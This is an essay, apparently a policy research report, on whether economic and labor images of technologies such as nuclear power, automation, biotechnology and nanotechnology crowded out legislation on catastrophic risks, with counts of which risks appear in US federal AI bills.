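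The "progress" package, in which nuclear power stands for technical advance and economic growth, had no serious rival until about 1970. Its dominance affected how the media covered accidents. In 1966, fuel partly melted in the Detroit reactor that the unions had fought, and national news organizations paid little attention. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, journalists had several critical packages available.

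One critical image of nuclear power was "public accountability", which blamed companies for putting profit before safety and officials for failing to supervise them. Another held that nuclear power was not worth its cost. A third, "soft paths", favored small-scale and renewable energy, and was popular among activists but barely appeared in the media.

The "runaway" package is the closest to the loss-of-control image of AI. It presents nuclear power as something people released without understanding and can no longer control, like a genie that won't go back into its bottle or Frankenstein's monster turning on its maker. Gamson and Modigliani found it prominent after Three Mile Island, often as dark humor in cartoons. But no one thought a reactor had aims of its own, and an operator could shut one down, so people feared accidents, waste and society's dependence on a choice already made.

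They also noted that the package was fatalistic. If the technology is already out of control, there is little to ask a legislature for. The "public accountability" package identified culprits and remedies, such as independent regulators and stricter inspection. The lawsuits and licensing challenges that changed policy were based on narrow complaints about cooling systems, warm water and missing environmental reviews. A fear of losing control can therefore spread widely without producing a bill. For AI, the relevant measure is how often speakers connect that fear to a specific duty, such as testing or a shutdown requirement.

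Public opinion turned against nuclear power later than magazine headlines did. Through most of the 1970s, polls found that more Americans supported building nuclear plants than opposed it, which fits the defeat of anti-nuclear ballot measures. Opponents outnumbered supporters only after Three Mile Island. Magazine titles therefore measure the image that journalists and active opponents were using. Committees, courts and agencies responded to that image while much of the public still held the older, economic one.

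### What accidents did to the law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland tested whether sudden disasters change agendas. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign that greater harm may follow. Its damage falls on a particular place or community. Officials and the public learn of it at about the same time, so officials and industry have no time to settle on an interpretation before everyone else hears the news.

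Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Three Mile Island also led to a rush of hearings, but little legislation. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already entrenched, and each side could treat the accident as proof. Opponents pointed to the damaged reactor, while supporters noted that the containment building had held and nobody had died.

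In November 1979 the House rejected a proposal by Edward Markey of Massachusetts to suspend construction permits for several months. A 1980 law dealt with emergency planning and raised the maximum fines. Most of the response to the Three Mile Island accident came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975. It held up new operating licenses for about a year and ordered changes to training, control rooms and emergency plans, all using powers Congress had already given it.

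The accident had a large effect on rules but little on statutes. The comparison with oil also suggests that an accident most readily produces a law when a bill has already been worked out and the remaining dispute is narrow. If there is neither a bill ready nor an agency able to act, a serious AI accident could produce months of hearings and little else.

### Did the safety image stop the reactors?

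The collapse of the American nuclear industry looks like the strongest evidence for the influence of the safety image. Utilities ordered about 30 reactors in 1967, fewer than 10 in 1969, about 40 in 1973 and only 4 in 1975. They placed their last orders of the century in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

Reactor orders quadrupled between 1969 and 1973, when most titles were already unfavorable, so bad publicity alone did not stop the industry. Falling orders cannot have caused the new image either, because magazines, senators and judges had turned critical before orders collapsed.

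Money explains the timing of the collapse better. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, but in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, it did not grow at all. Utilities had more plants planned than they needed, so they postponed coal plants as well as reactors. High interest rates hurt nuclear power especially, because most of a reactor's cost comes before it earns anything. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office calculated that the 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates.

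The cost and safety explanations overlap, however. Regulators had fewer than two dozen guides to acceptable reactor design in 1971 and more than 140 by 1978. New requirements often arrived while a plant was under construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest during the delay. The safety image, through these rules, thus accounts for some of the industry's cost problem. Utilities also added to costs by scaling up quickly to reactors much larger than any they had run, with little experience of building them. The yearly series cannot show how much of the overrun came from each.

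*The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that the industry's decline produced the protest, rather than the reverse. On this account, trouble in financial and energy markets in the early 1970s led politicians and the industry to defend nuclear power publicly, which gave people a visible target and a shared sense of injustice. The dates fit this explanation for the mass protests, such as those that began at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in 1976, after orders had collapsed, but not for the lawsuits and critical hearings of 1968 to 1971.

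Foreign comparisons provide limited evidence. France cancelled only two reactor projects in the period when American utilities were abandoning theirs. Nuclear power came to supply more than three-quarters of France's electricity, but never more than a fifth of electricity in the United States. French opponents had no equivalent of the American courts, state legislatures and licensing hearings. However, France also had a single state-owned utility, standardized designs and government-backed borrowing, so the comparison doesn't show whether venues or costs explain the difference. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) applies the Baumgartner and Jones model to fifty years of British policy and finds only partial support for it, along with weaknesses. The British industry's worst moment came in 1989 because of cost rather than a safety image, when the government's attempt to privatize electricity exposed how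 expensive the reactors were.

Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that a new image and new venues ended a policy monopoly and led to many more safety rules. The evidence that they ended reactor building is weak, because rising costs and flat demand might have done so anyway. Similarly, when an AI law seems to result from a change in AI's image, changes in the industry's finances over the same period might explain it instead.

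### Did the economic image delay safety rules?

In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident at a reactor near a city could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would not cover losses on that scale, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million and had the government pay most of it. Legislators accepted that the risk was real but treated it mainly as an obstacle to investment.

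The commission later had the study updated for larger reactors. By 1965 the researchers were finding that the consequences could be worse, but the commission did not release the work until 1973. That year it also adopted firm standards for emergency core cooling systems, which are meant to prevent a meltdown when a reactor loses its normal coolant. The standards followed long hearings in which scientists inside and outside the agency criticized its interim rules.

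Of the forms of crowding out, jurisdiction capture fits this record best. One committee received every bill, one agency held the evidence, and both aimed to expand the industry. Attention displacement fits poorly. In 1957 and 1959 the joint committee held long hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, so it had time for radiation hazards, and there were few reactor-safety bills for other business to push aside. California's waste law looks a little like vehicle substitution, since legislators offered it as an alternative to the ballot measure, but the measure lost by two to one and probably would have failed anyway.

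The length of the delay is harder to estimate. The largest reactors that utilities ordered in the late 1960s were several times the size of those running at the start of the decade, and engineers concluded only then that a meltdown in one might breach its containment building. An independent regulator in 1960 would have asked tougher questions, but it could not have written rules for problems nobody had yet identified.

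The monopoly also created some of the openings that its opponents later used. The Price-Anderson Act made the safety advisers a permanent body, required them to publish their reports, and required public hearings on reactor applications. The joint committee added these provisions after the quarrel over the Detroit permit, and by 1970 many opponents were using the hearings. The 1974 law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission was mainly a response to the energy crisis. Its sponsors wanted a new agency to develop energy supplies, but the law also created the separate safety regulator that critics had sought. Both laws were written for the industry's benefit but bundled in safety provisions.

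### Pesticides and smoking

Pesticides went through a similar change of image, but the industry did not collapse. In 1957 the Agriculture Department persuaded others that it could eradicate the fire ant, and it sprayed large areas of the South from the air. Baumgartner and Jones write in their outline that two decades later the public linked pesticides with cancer and toxic waste. Critical coverage grew from the late 1950s, before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* appeared in 1962, but President Nixon did not move regulation from the Agriculture Department to the new Environmental Protection Agency until 1970. The new image and venue brought stricter regulation and a ban on most uses of DDT, yet farmers used more pesticides through the 1970s because pesticides were still profitable. This strengthens the case that cost did much of the damage to nuclear power.

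Smoking is harder to fit into the theory. Magazine coverage of tobacco was rarely favorable throughout the century, so the main change in the 1950s and 1960s was in the amount of coverage, and Congress held few health hearings before 1964. The health image then prevailed in the press and in several committees, but the agriculture committees kept the farm image, and federal price supports for growers lasted until 2004. Baumgartner and Jones proposed in their outline that public attention tends to settle on one image of an issue at a time. That may describe magazines well, but in Congress two opposed images of tobacco governed different laws for forty years.

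## Evidence from automation, genetic engineering and nanotechnology

The crowding-out claim covers technologies whose labor or industrial image lasted, which excludes nuclear power and pesticides, since their image shifted from economic benefit to danger. Congress treated automation as a labor issue from about 1955 to 1966 and nanotechnology as an industrial one in 2003. It first considered genetic engineering as a hazard, in the 1970s, before the technology became an industry.

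### Automation: hearings and a training law

In 1955 "automation" was too new a word for standard dictionaries. People used it for factory machines that pass parts to one another and correct their own errors, and increasingly for computers. That October a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report held the first congressional hearings on the subject. According to the Joint Committee's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), members heard nine days of testimony from union leaders, manufacturers, engineers and economists, none of whom opposed automation. The members were most disturbed by a looming shortage of scientists and skilled workers, at a time when the Soviet Union was graduating engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States. They called for better schools and saw no need for major economic legislation. They mentioned military uses of automation only in passing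 because their parent committee dealt with civilian employment.

Rising unemployment then strengthened the labor image. The rate rose from 3.9 percent in 1947 to 5.7 percent in 1960, and Conversable Economist (2014) puts it at 7.1 percent by May 1961. That month, President Kennedy asked Congress for a program to retrain workers whose skills automation had made obsolete.

Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Some thought the economy had too little spending to employ everyone. Others thought the unemployed had the wrong skills or lived in the wrong places, and that more spending would only raise prices. Retraining suited the second diagnosis and appealed across party lines. Kremen explains in *MDTA*, a history of the training law, that liberals saw retraining as a way to rescue people from unemployment, while conservatives saw it as a way to reduce the unemployment rolls.

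The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 paid for courses and for allowances for unemployed people taking them. Most of the fight over it was about who would run the training. The Labor Department wanted to run it, while the American Vocational Association, a lobby for vocational teachers and schools, wanted education officials to do so. The association proposed 34 amendments, and the Senate subcommittee accepted 20, which returned the design of the courses to state vocational boards and the federal education department. The Senate passed the bill by 60 to 31 in August 1961, and the House passed a similar version by 354 to 62 the following February.

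Unions had not pressed for this law. Kremen found that they considered retraining a low priority and preferred more public spending, and that the building trades feared competition with their own apprenticeships. The quarrel between the two departments finally mobilized the labor federation, the AFL-CIO. A strong labor image can therefore lead to a law that differs from what organized labor most wants.

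### Automation: the overtime bill and the commission

The measure that would have cost employers the most got longer hearings but failed. President Johnson asked Congress to require double pay for certain overtime, so that firms would hire more people instead of having existing staff work longer. The catalog entries for the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Overtime Penalty Pay Act of 1964* (1964) list 18 days of hearings on double pay. The same committee had spent 12 days in 1961 on automation and employment and 3 on the training bills. The ordinary overtime rate was still time-and-a-half in 1998 (Whittaker, *Federal Regulation of Working Hours*, 1998). The bill would have regulated working hours but not automation itself. By making labor more expensive, it might have encouraged some firms to automate faster.

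A shorter working week disappeared from the agenda for much longer. Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, raised it before Congress in 1955. The Senate then held no hearing on it for nearly 70 years, according to the Royal Examiner's *Senators Hear the Case for Cutting Americans’ Work Week to 32 Hours*.

Several senators proposed a national commission on automation. By July 1964 a labor subcommittee was considering four such measures and had heard some 26 witnesses (Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare, *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964). The measure by Senator Jacob Javits of New York opened by declaring technological change essential to national prosperity and power. The bill Johnson signed that August required the commission to look ten years ahead and recommend ways to promote technological change, help people move between jobs, and share the costs that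 fell on displaced workers.

*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The report argued that technology affected which workers lost their jobs, but that weak demand explained why so many people had been unemployed since the Korean War. The commission's fourteen members, who included Walter Reuther, the heads of IBM and Texas Instruments, and the economist Robert Solow, recommended that government act as employer of last resort and guarantee families a minimum income. Congress did not permanently guarantee either jobs or income, though it paid for temporary public jobs in the 1970s. When the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment was 3.8 percent and the issue was no longer urgent. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* thought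 the commission's purpose had been to dispel the fear of technological unemployment.

None of this limited the technology. Congress did not tax automated machinery or require it to be licensed or tested. Howard Bowen, the commission's chairman, wrote in a personal introduction that nobody should think of deliberately slowing technological progress. The union leaders on the commission wanted a more urgent report, but they did not want to slow the technology either. The closest thing to a charge on automation came from private agreements. Armour, a meatpacking company, paid a levy on its shipments into a retraining fund, up to $500,000.

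### The warning about automation that went nowhere

Some people at the time feared losing control of machines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Science* in 1960 that a machine that learns could pursue the purpose people had given it in ways they did not want, and too quickly for them to stop it. In 1949 he had also written to Reuther to warn that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment. Reuther raised the warning about jobs before Congress and as a member of the commission. The commission's closing list of recommendations covers training, pensions, hospitals, housing and pollution, but not the risk of losing control of machines.

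There is little sign that Congress was paying attention to Wiener's fear, so the labor image of automation probably did not crowd it out. The labor image also did not stop unions and legislators from acting on catastrophic risks elsewhere. Reuther's union was fighting the experimental reactor near Detroit while it was lobbying about automation. In September 1961, a month after the Senate passed the training bill, Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and in 1963 the Senate approved a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

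Jurisdiction had a more visible effect. The 1955 subcommittee was concerned with jobs, so it set military automation aside. In 1964 Joseph Clark, chair of the Senate labor subcommittee, hoped the commission would consider how disarmament would affect employment and defense work. A subject involving catastrophic risk could thus enter a labor venue as a question about jobs. This is mild evidence for jurisdiction capture, since other committees could still take up the dangers themselves, and did so for nuclear weapons.

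The pollution proposals are a small example of bundling. A commission created in response to unemployment was able to recommend that polluters bear the cost of their pollution because its legal mandate also included how technology could meet community needs. A recent bill in the U.S. Congress would give a proposed robotics commission a different scope, covering commerce, economic competitiveness and national security.

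### Recombinant DNA: a hazard without a law

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents. After colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape and spread the genes, he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and laboratories largely complied.

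In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. The precautions were physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, while companies could do so voluntarily. The organizers had kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the rules addressed accidents but not misuse.

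Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate health subcommittee, objected that scientists alone had decided both to stop the work and to resume it. The public argument grew in the summer of 1976, when Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such work for several months. A review board of local residents recommended allowing it with extra safeguards.

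In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, and the Carter administration supported legislation. A main purpose was to extend the NIH guidelines to private companies. Sponsors disagreed about who should regulate the research. Kennedy wanted an independent commission, partly because the NIH was both funding the research and policing it, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with reactors. A House bill by Paul Rogers of Florida left regulation with the health department. Sponsors also disagreed about whether federal rules should preempt local ones, since universities feared different rules in every town, while Cambridge and its supporters wanted to keep the right to be stricter.

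Scientific societies lobbied against the bills, arguing that a statute would freeze rules that needed to change with the evidence. New evidence also reassured many biologists. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes in it. Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own inside living cells, which suggested that similar recombination already happened in nature. Kennedy gave up his bill that September. A House bill got through committee in 1978 but never came to a floor vote.

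Labor and industrial images can't explain much about why the bills failed. The prevailing image in Congress was danger, and the bills had hearings, sponsors and White House support. The first great commercial success, human insulin made by bacteria, was announced in September 1978, a year after Kennedy retreated. The industrial image had some part in the outcome, since companies and universities lobbied and warned that strict rules would send research abroad. But rival bills, a dispute over preemption, and agency guidelines that already covered most of the work explain a good deal of the failure.

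The other large explanation is that estimates of the hazard fell. Many of the scientists who judged the risk small also wanted to get on with their experiments, and the Falmouth conclusion covered only one crippled strain. But the NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from the end of 1978, and years of work produced no epidemic from an engineered laboratory organism. Congress may have dropped the issue in 1978, a year after taking it up, simply because it listened to the people who knew most.

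### Biotechnology as an industry

In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium, and the biotechnology company Genentech first sold shares to the public. Six years later the Reagan administration divided the regulation of biotechnology products among the Agriculture Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, using laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. The arrangement was still in place more than thirty years later, when a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing listed proposals from 2008, 2011 and 2017 to revise the agencies' rules, none of which the agencies had completed.

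The industrial image took time to become established. After the regulatory structure was in place, *Congress Must Take the Lead in Biotech*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, complained that Americans still thought of biotechnology as a regulatory and legal problem more than an economic opportunity. A later U.S. House agriculture hearing introduced the subject in terms of new products and expanding markets. House science committee chair Brian Babin has called biotechnology a strategic capability that supports the economy, health and national security, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biological societies.

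In *Structure and Opportunity*, Sheingate (2006) followed congressional attention to biotechnology over thirty years and found that committees with broad jurisdictions were more active on it than those with narrow ones. The size of the effect varied widely, even within one policy area. Sheingate argues that attention depends on how well a new issue fits the existing committee structure. An agriculture committee, for example, has an obvious reason to hold hearings on engineered corn but not on cloned embryos.

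The second study, *Promotion Versus Precaution*, examines why American policy encourages genetically modified crops but is cautious about stem cells and cloning, though both come from the same science. Sheingate (2006) traced the split through congressional hearings. Different kinds of committees held the hearings on each application, weighed risks and benefits differently, and involved different interest groups. Early choices then reinforced themselves. Sheingate attributes much of the difference between American and European biotechnology policy to this process.

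Genetic engineering provides the best evidence of the three cases for jurisdiction capture, but the committees that promoted engineered crops did not stop other legislators from restricting embryo research. Since 1996 Congress has attached a ban on federal funding for research that destroys human embryos to its annual spending bills. Crops and embryos had separate policy images, venues and laws, much as farm supports and health warnings did for tobacco. Sheingate's results are based on hearings, which measure attention, so they show who took up the subject and how, but not whether a different committee would have written stricter rules for crops.

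Misuse was also legislated separately. In 1995 an American microbiologist with ties to white supremacist groups bought plague bacteria by mail, and Congress responded in a 1996 antiterrorism act by requiring federal control over transfers of dangerous pathogens. After someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists in 2001, Congress extended the controls to laboratories that only possessed such pathogens. Both laws passed while the industrial image of biotechnology was strong, but they passed under an image of terrorism that a recent event had made vivid.

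### Nanotechnology: a catastrophic risk inside an industrial law

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules one at a time. He warned that if such machines escaped and kept copying themselves, they could consume the living world, which became known as the "gray goo" scenario. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that people should give up research this dangerous. Michael Crichton's bestselling 2002 novel *Prey* was about a swarm of escaped nanomachines. Of the fears in these cases, this one most resembles the loss-of-control image of AI, because the machines would multiply and act with nobody operating them.

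Few legislators saw the subject this way. The federal government already had a research program, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, whose supporters talked about new materials, medicine and competition with Japan and Europe. The House science committee and the Senate commerce committee handled the bills that led to the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, and the House passed its version by 405 to 19. President George W. Bush signed the act in December 2003. Its stated purposes include American leadership and industrial competitiveness. It authorized about $3.7 billion over four years, less than 1 percent of it for the Environmental Protection Agency.

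In April 2003 the House science committee heard four witnesses on the social consequences of nanotechnology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil discussed self-replicating machines at length. The chemist Vicki Colvin pointed to genetically modified food as a technology that had lost the public's trust, and urged early research on whether engineered particles were toxic. By that argument, safety research would protect the industry, which gave legislators who favored the nanotechnology bill a reason to include such research in it.

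The final act ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the responsible development of nanotechnology. The subjects listed for the study began with self-replicating machines and their release into the environment, and included the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. Another clause asked officials to consider the possibility of "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Fears of losing control of technology thus entered federal law in 2003, in a bill whose main purpose was economic growth.

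The House version of the act called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, building things molecule by molecule as Drexler proposed, was feasible. The sponsors changed the subject in the final text to molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, a process many chemists already studied. Drexler's supporters blamed industry lobbying for the change. The Council delivered this study and the one on responsible development in 2006 as part of *A Matter of Size*, a review of the whole research program. *A Matter of Size* concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well manufacturing of Drexler's kind would work, and suggested funding experiments. Its discussion of responsible development focused on the effects of engineered particles on health and the environment. It proposed no rules for self-replicating machines, and Congress has not written any.

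By then many experts considered the danger remote. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had argued that no mechanical hand could place atoms the way Drexler imagined, because the fingers would be too thick and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler disputed this, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular factories would not need to copy themselves, and that a runaway replicator would be very unlikely to arise unless someone built it on purpose. This moved the remaining worry from loss of control toward misuse.

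The studies also show one safety concern displacing another, which the crowding-out claim overlooks. Self-replicating machines lost most of the attention to toxic particles, which scientists could already test in a laboratory, rather than directly to jobs and growth. The industrial image may still have made this shift easier, because companies had far more to fear from headlines about gray goo than from toxicology.

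### Comparing the cases

| Case | Main image in Congress | Venue | Law | Fate of the catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1955–1966 | Labor | Economic and labor committees; Labor Department; national commission | Training act, 1962; commission, 1964 | Wiener's warning had no place in the commission's recommendations |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1979 | Hazard | Health committees; NIH | None | NIH issued safety rules, then relaxed them |
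| Biotechnology, from 1980 | Industrial for crops, moral for embryos, terrorism for pathogens | Several committees; three main product regulators | Older laws for crops; annual embryo funding ban; pathogen laws, 1996 and 2002 | Accidents stayed mainly with agencies; misuse reached statute |
| Nanotechnology, 2000–2006 | Industrial | Science and commerce committees; research agencies | Research act, 2003 | One required study, no rules |

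Each form of crowding out fits only part of the record. Jurisdiction capture has the most support, from Sheingate's evidence on hearings and the 1955 subcommittee's decision to leave out military uses. Attention displacement by a labor or industrial image is hard to find, partly because Congress had paid so little attention to the catastrophic versions of automation and nanotechnology in the first place. Vehicle substitution would require a rival bill that lost its place to the one that passed. Recombinant DNA had rival bills, but they competed with each other, and an agency's guidelines reduced the demand for a law. In nanotechnology, bundling produced only a study.

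The absence of a statute in all three cases doesn't show whether legislators judged the hazard small. With recombinant DNA, they had tests, expert meetings and a growing safety record, and dropping the bills was defensible. With nanotechnology, eminent chemists and engineers disagreed, and legislators asked for advice before deciding anything. With automation, nobody seems to have made a judgment. Wiener's machine didn't exist, the commission's mandate extended only ten years ahead, and unemployment was already visible to everyone.

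Three cases cannot support a general claim that economic images crowd out catastrophic risks. The missing laws have at least four possible explanations: crowding out, friction, an agency that had already acted, and a hazard that experts thought small or distant. The cases differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. All three cases are American, and historians have studied the well-known controversies, so warnings that never reached a hearing are mostly missing. The feared disasters also did not happen, which makes inaction look wiser than it may have been.

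A harder test would be a technology with a favorable economic image and a serious hazard that specialists had already identified. Leaded gasoline comes close, although its harm was gradual rather than catastrophic. Public-health scientists warned about it at a federal conference in 1925. The government let sales resume the next year, and national limits on lead in gasoline came only in the 1970s. But the delay could reflect the industry's control over research as much as the appeal of a better fuel.

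## Which risks appear in the text of AI bills and laws

Unlike with the older technologies, researchers have collected AI bills and laws as they appeared, including hundreds that failed, and coded which risks each one addresses. If labor and industrial policy images crowd out catastrophic risks, these texts should address jobs and growth often and misuse or loss of control rarely. The counts only partly match this prediction.

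### The AGORA archive and the MIT map

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a public collection of laws, bills, regulations, executive orders and standards, mostly from the US federal government. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory launched it in July 2024 with researchers at Purdue University. It has grown from several hundred documents to more than 1,000.

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules for including documents in the archive. A document must directly and substantively address the development, deployment or use of AI. Screeners reject texts that mention AI only in passing or in a preamble, such as the "findings" that open many bills. They also reject laws older than modern machine learning, even if those laws apply to AI. For example, AGORA excludes the Civil Rights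 Act of 1964 but would include federal guidance applying it to discriminatory AI. Large packages are split into parts, so the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces, becomes a few dozen separate documents.

An annotator decides which of 77 codes apply to each document, and a colleague reviews the result. To test this process, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of people. Agreement averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but ranged from 0.43 to 1 across individual codes. The risk codes follow a federal standards agency's list, with broad headings such as bias, security and safety. A rule about uncontrollable models would probably get the same "safety" code as a rule about drones that fly without GPS.

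The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has recoded AGORA's documents using a list of 24 risks that fits the images of AI better. The list has separate entries for declining job quality, for cyberattacks and weapons, and for AI that pursues its own goals. As Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each document one of three scores on each risk:

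- 1 if the document doesn't mention the risk
- 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures
- 3 if it describes measures and clear procedures for dealing with the risk, typically in a paragraph or more

A bill or law counts as covering a risk only if its text addresses the risk itself. For example, a bill that creates an oversight board doesn't count as covering "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

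This coding has had few checks. Before the full run, the MIT team compared several models with expert reviewers on six documents, and Claude did best. A systematic validation study was still under way in 2026, and the team meanwhile relied on spot checks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to count a risk as covered whenever a text uses governance language, and asks readers to treat the scores as signs of broad patterns. An older version of its dashboard, *AI Governance Map*, advised against relying on the results for "governance failure" because the model didn't interpret the term well enough.

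Errors of this kind distort the counts for rare risks most. Suppose the model wrongly finds a risk in 2 percent of the documents that lack it. In a collection of 684 documents, about 13 of the mentions would be false for a risk with 38 recorded mentions, but only about 7 for a risk with 332.

### What 684 federal documents contain

Hung and colleagues used the MIT scores to study 684 federal documents whose last major step, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows their counts for the risks closest to the policy images of AI. A score of 2 or 3 counts as a mention, and a score of 3 also counts as detailed treatment.

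| Risk | Mentions | Share of all documents | Detailed treatments | Detailed as share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22% |
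| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16% |

Labor harms and loss of control each appear in only about one document in twenty, and about 1 percent of documents treat either one in detail. A related category, devaluation of human effort, covers people such as artists and writers whose work AI can imitate. Counting it as labor harm would add at most 16 mentions and no detailed treatments.

Misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons comes up three times as often as either labor harms or loss of control. It receives nearly five times as many detailed treatments as loss of control and seven times as many as labor harms. An appendix to the paper swaps the definitions of this category and the fraud and scams category, which looks like a slip in preparing the table. If the swap did affect the coding, the misuse figures would be higher, at 160 mentions and 62 detailed treatments.

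The gap between misuse and loss of control is less certain than it looks in the table, because the "dangerous capabilities" category includes both. It covers models that can, for instance, help build weapons, deceive people or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from malicious users or from the model's own behavior. Loss of control has 10 detailed treatments in its own category. It would have 50, slightly more than cyberattacks and weapons, if all 40 under "dangerous capabilities" concerned loss of control and none overlapped with those 10.

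System security, the most frequently mentioned risk, covers attacks on AI systems, such as a hacker stealing a system's data or manipulating its output. Misuse, by contrast, means using AI to cause harm. Many of the documents that mention system security direct a government department to protect software it has bought, so they are weak evidence of whether legislators fear a catastrophe.

Labor fears take up too little of federal text to have crowded out loss of control. Hung and colleagues observe that risks matching an established regulatory category, such as privacy or security, are more likely to receive operational detail, while others stay vague. This may help explain why misuse got in. Governments have long experience with weapons and computer crime, so a drafter can adapt an existing program to cover AI, but no comparable program exists for a model that resists correction. On labor,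 Hung and colleagues suggest that disputes over who gains and loses from AI make consensus hard to reach. They did not test either explanation, but both describe obstacles to legislating a particular risk more than one risk crowding out another.

The counts also pool six years, so they can't show changes over time, such as labor bills rising while loss-of-control bills fell. Hung and colleagues cross-tabulate each risk with fourteen economic sectors, but not with the other risks. A table showing how often labor harms and loss of control appear in the same document would be more useful here, since frequent overlap would be evidence of bundling.

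A different choice of documents can reverse the ranking. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay posted on a forum, scored 21 prominent instruments from 0 to 3 on 29 risks. The sample included the European Union's AI Act, international declarations, and AI companies' own safety policies. Alignment and control, the group that includes loss of control, scored highest, at 1.04, and economic risks scored lowest, at 0.30. Much of the difference comes from the companies' policies. Anthropic's, for example, scored 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the AI Act. The essay also selected instruments partly for their relevance to the most capable models, which favors loss of control.

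### What the labor and industrial counts miss

The MIT list contains only risks, so it misses the hopeful side of the labor image. A program that trains people to work with AI presents the technology as a matter of skills, but it scores a 1 because it describes no harm. For example, one section of the defense act for fiscal year 2021 lets the Pentagon fund classes in science and computing, including AI, for high-school students in the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps. The labor row of the table doesn't reflect such laws. Hung and colleagues' sector codes give a rough idea of how common they are, since 220 of the 684 documents mention education, although some of those concern schools' own use of AI.

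AGORA also excludes older labor law, such as federal rules on overtime, notice of mass layoffs and union bargaining, because it applies whether or not AI is the reason for a change at work. Congress could do a good deal for workers displaced by AI, for example by raising unemployment benefits, without adding a document to the archive. Older statutes that apply to misuse, such as those against hacking and biological weapons, are missing too. Almost no older law covers loss of control, so the similar counts for labor harms and loss of control don't reflect the large difference in legal protection.

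The MIT definition of "competitive dynamics" covers races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems, so the category doesn't measure the industrial image. Taken literally, the count means that more than a third of federal documents treat an AI race as a danger, which would be surprising given how much federal text aims to speed AI up. The model may have counted ordinary language about American competitiveness as mentions of this risk, which would also explain why only 16 percent of the mentions come with detailed measures. Until someone checks a sample by hand, the figure is a poor measure of either worry about racing or enthusiasm for it.

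### Proposed text and enacted text

The federal counts mix laws with bills that never passed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorted AGORA's documents by legal status and classed the great majority as "hard law", meaning binding obligations. Of these hard-law documents, 43 percent are in force, 46 percent are defunct, and the rest are proposals. The defunct bills show what legislators wanted to do, but counting them overstates how much became law, probably more for some risks than for others.

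The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 documents, all from laws that Congress passed between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from defense authorization acts and the other 36 from 19 separate laws. Military use and public safety were the most common applications.

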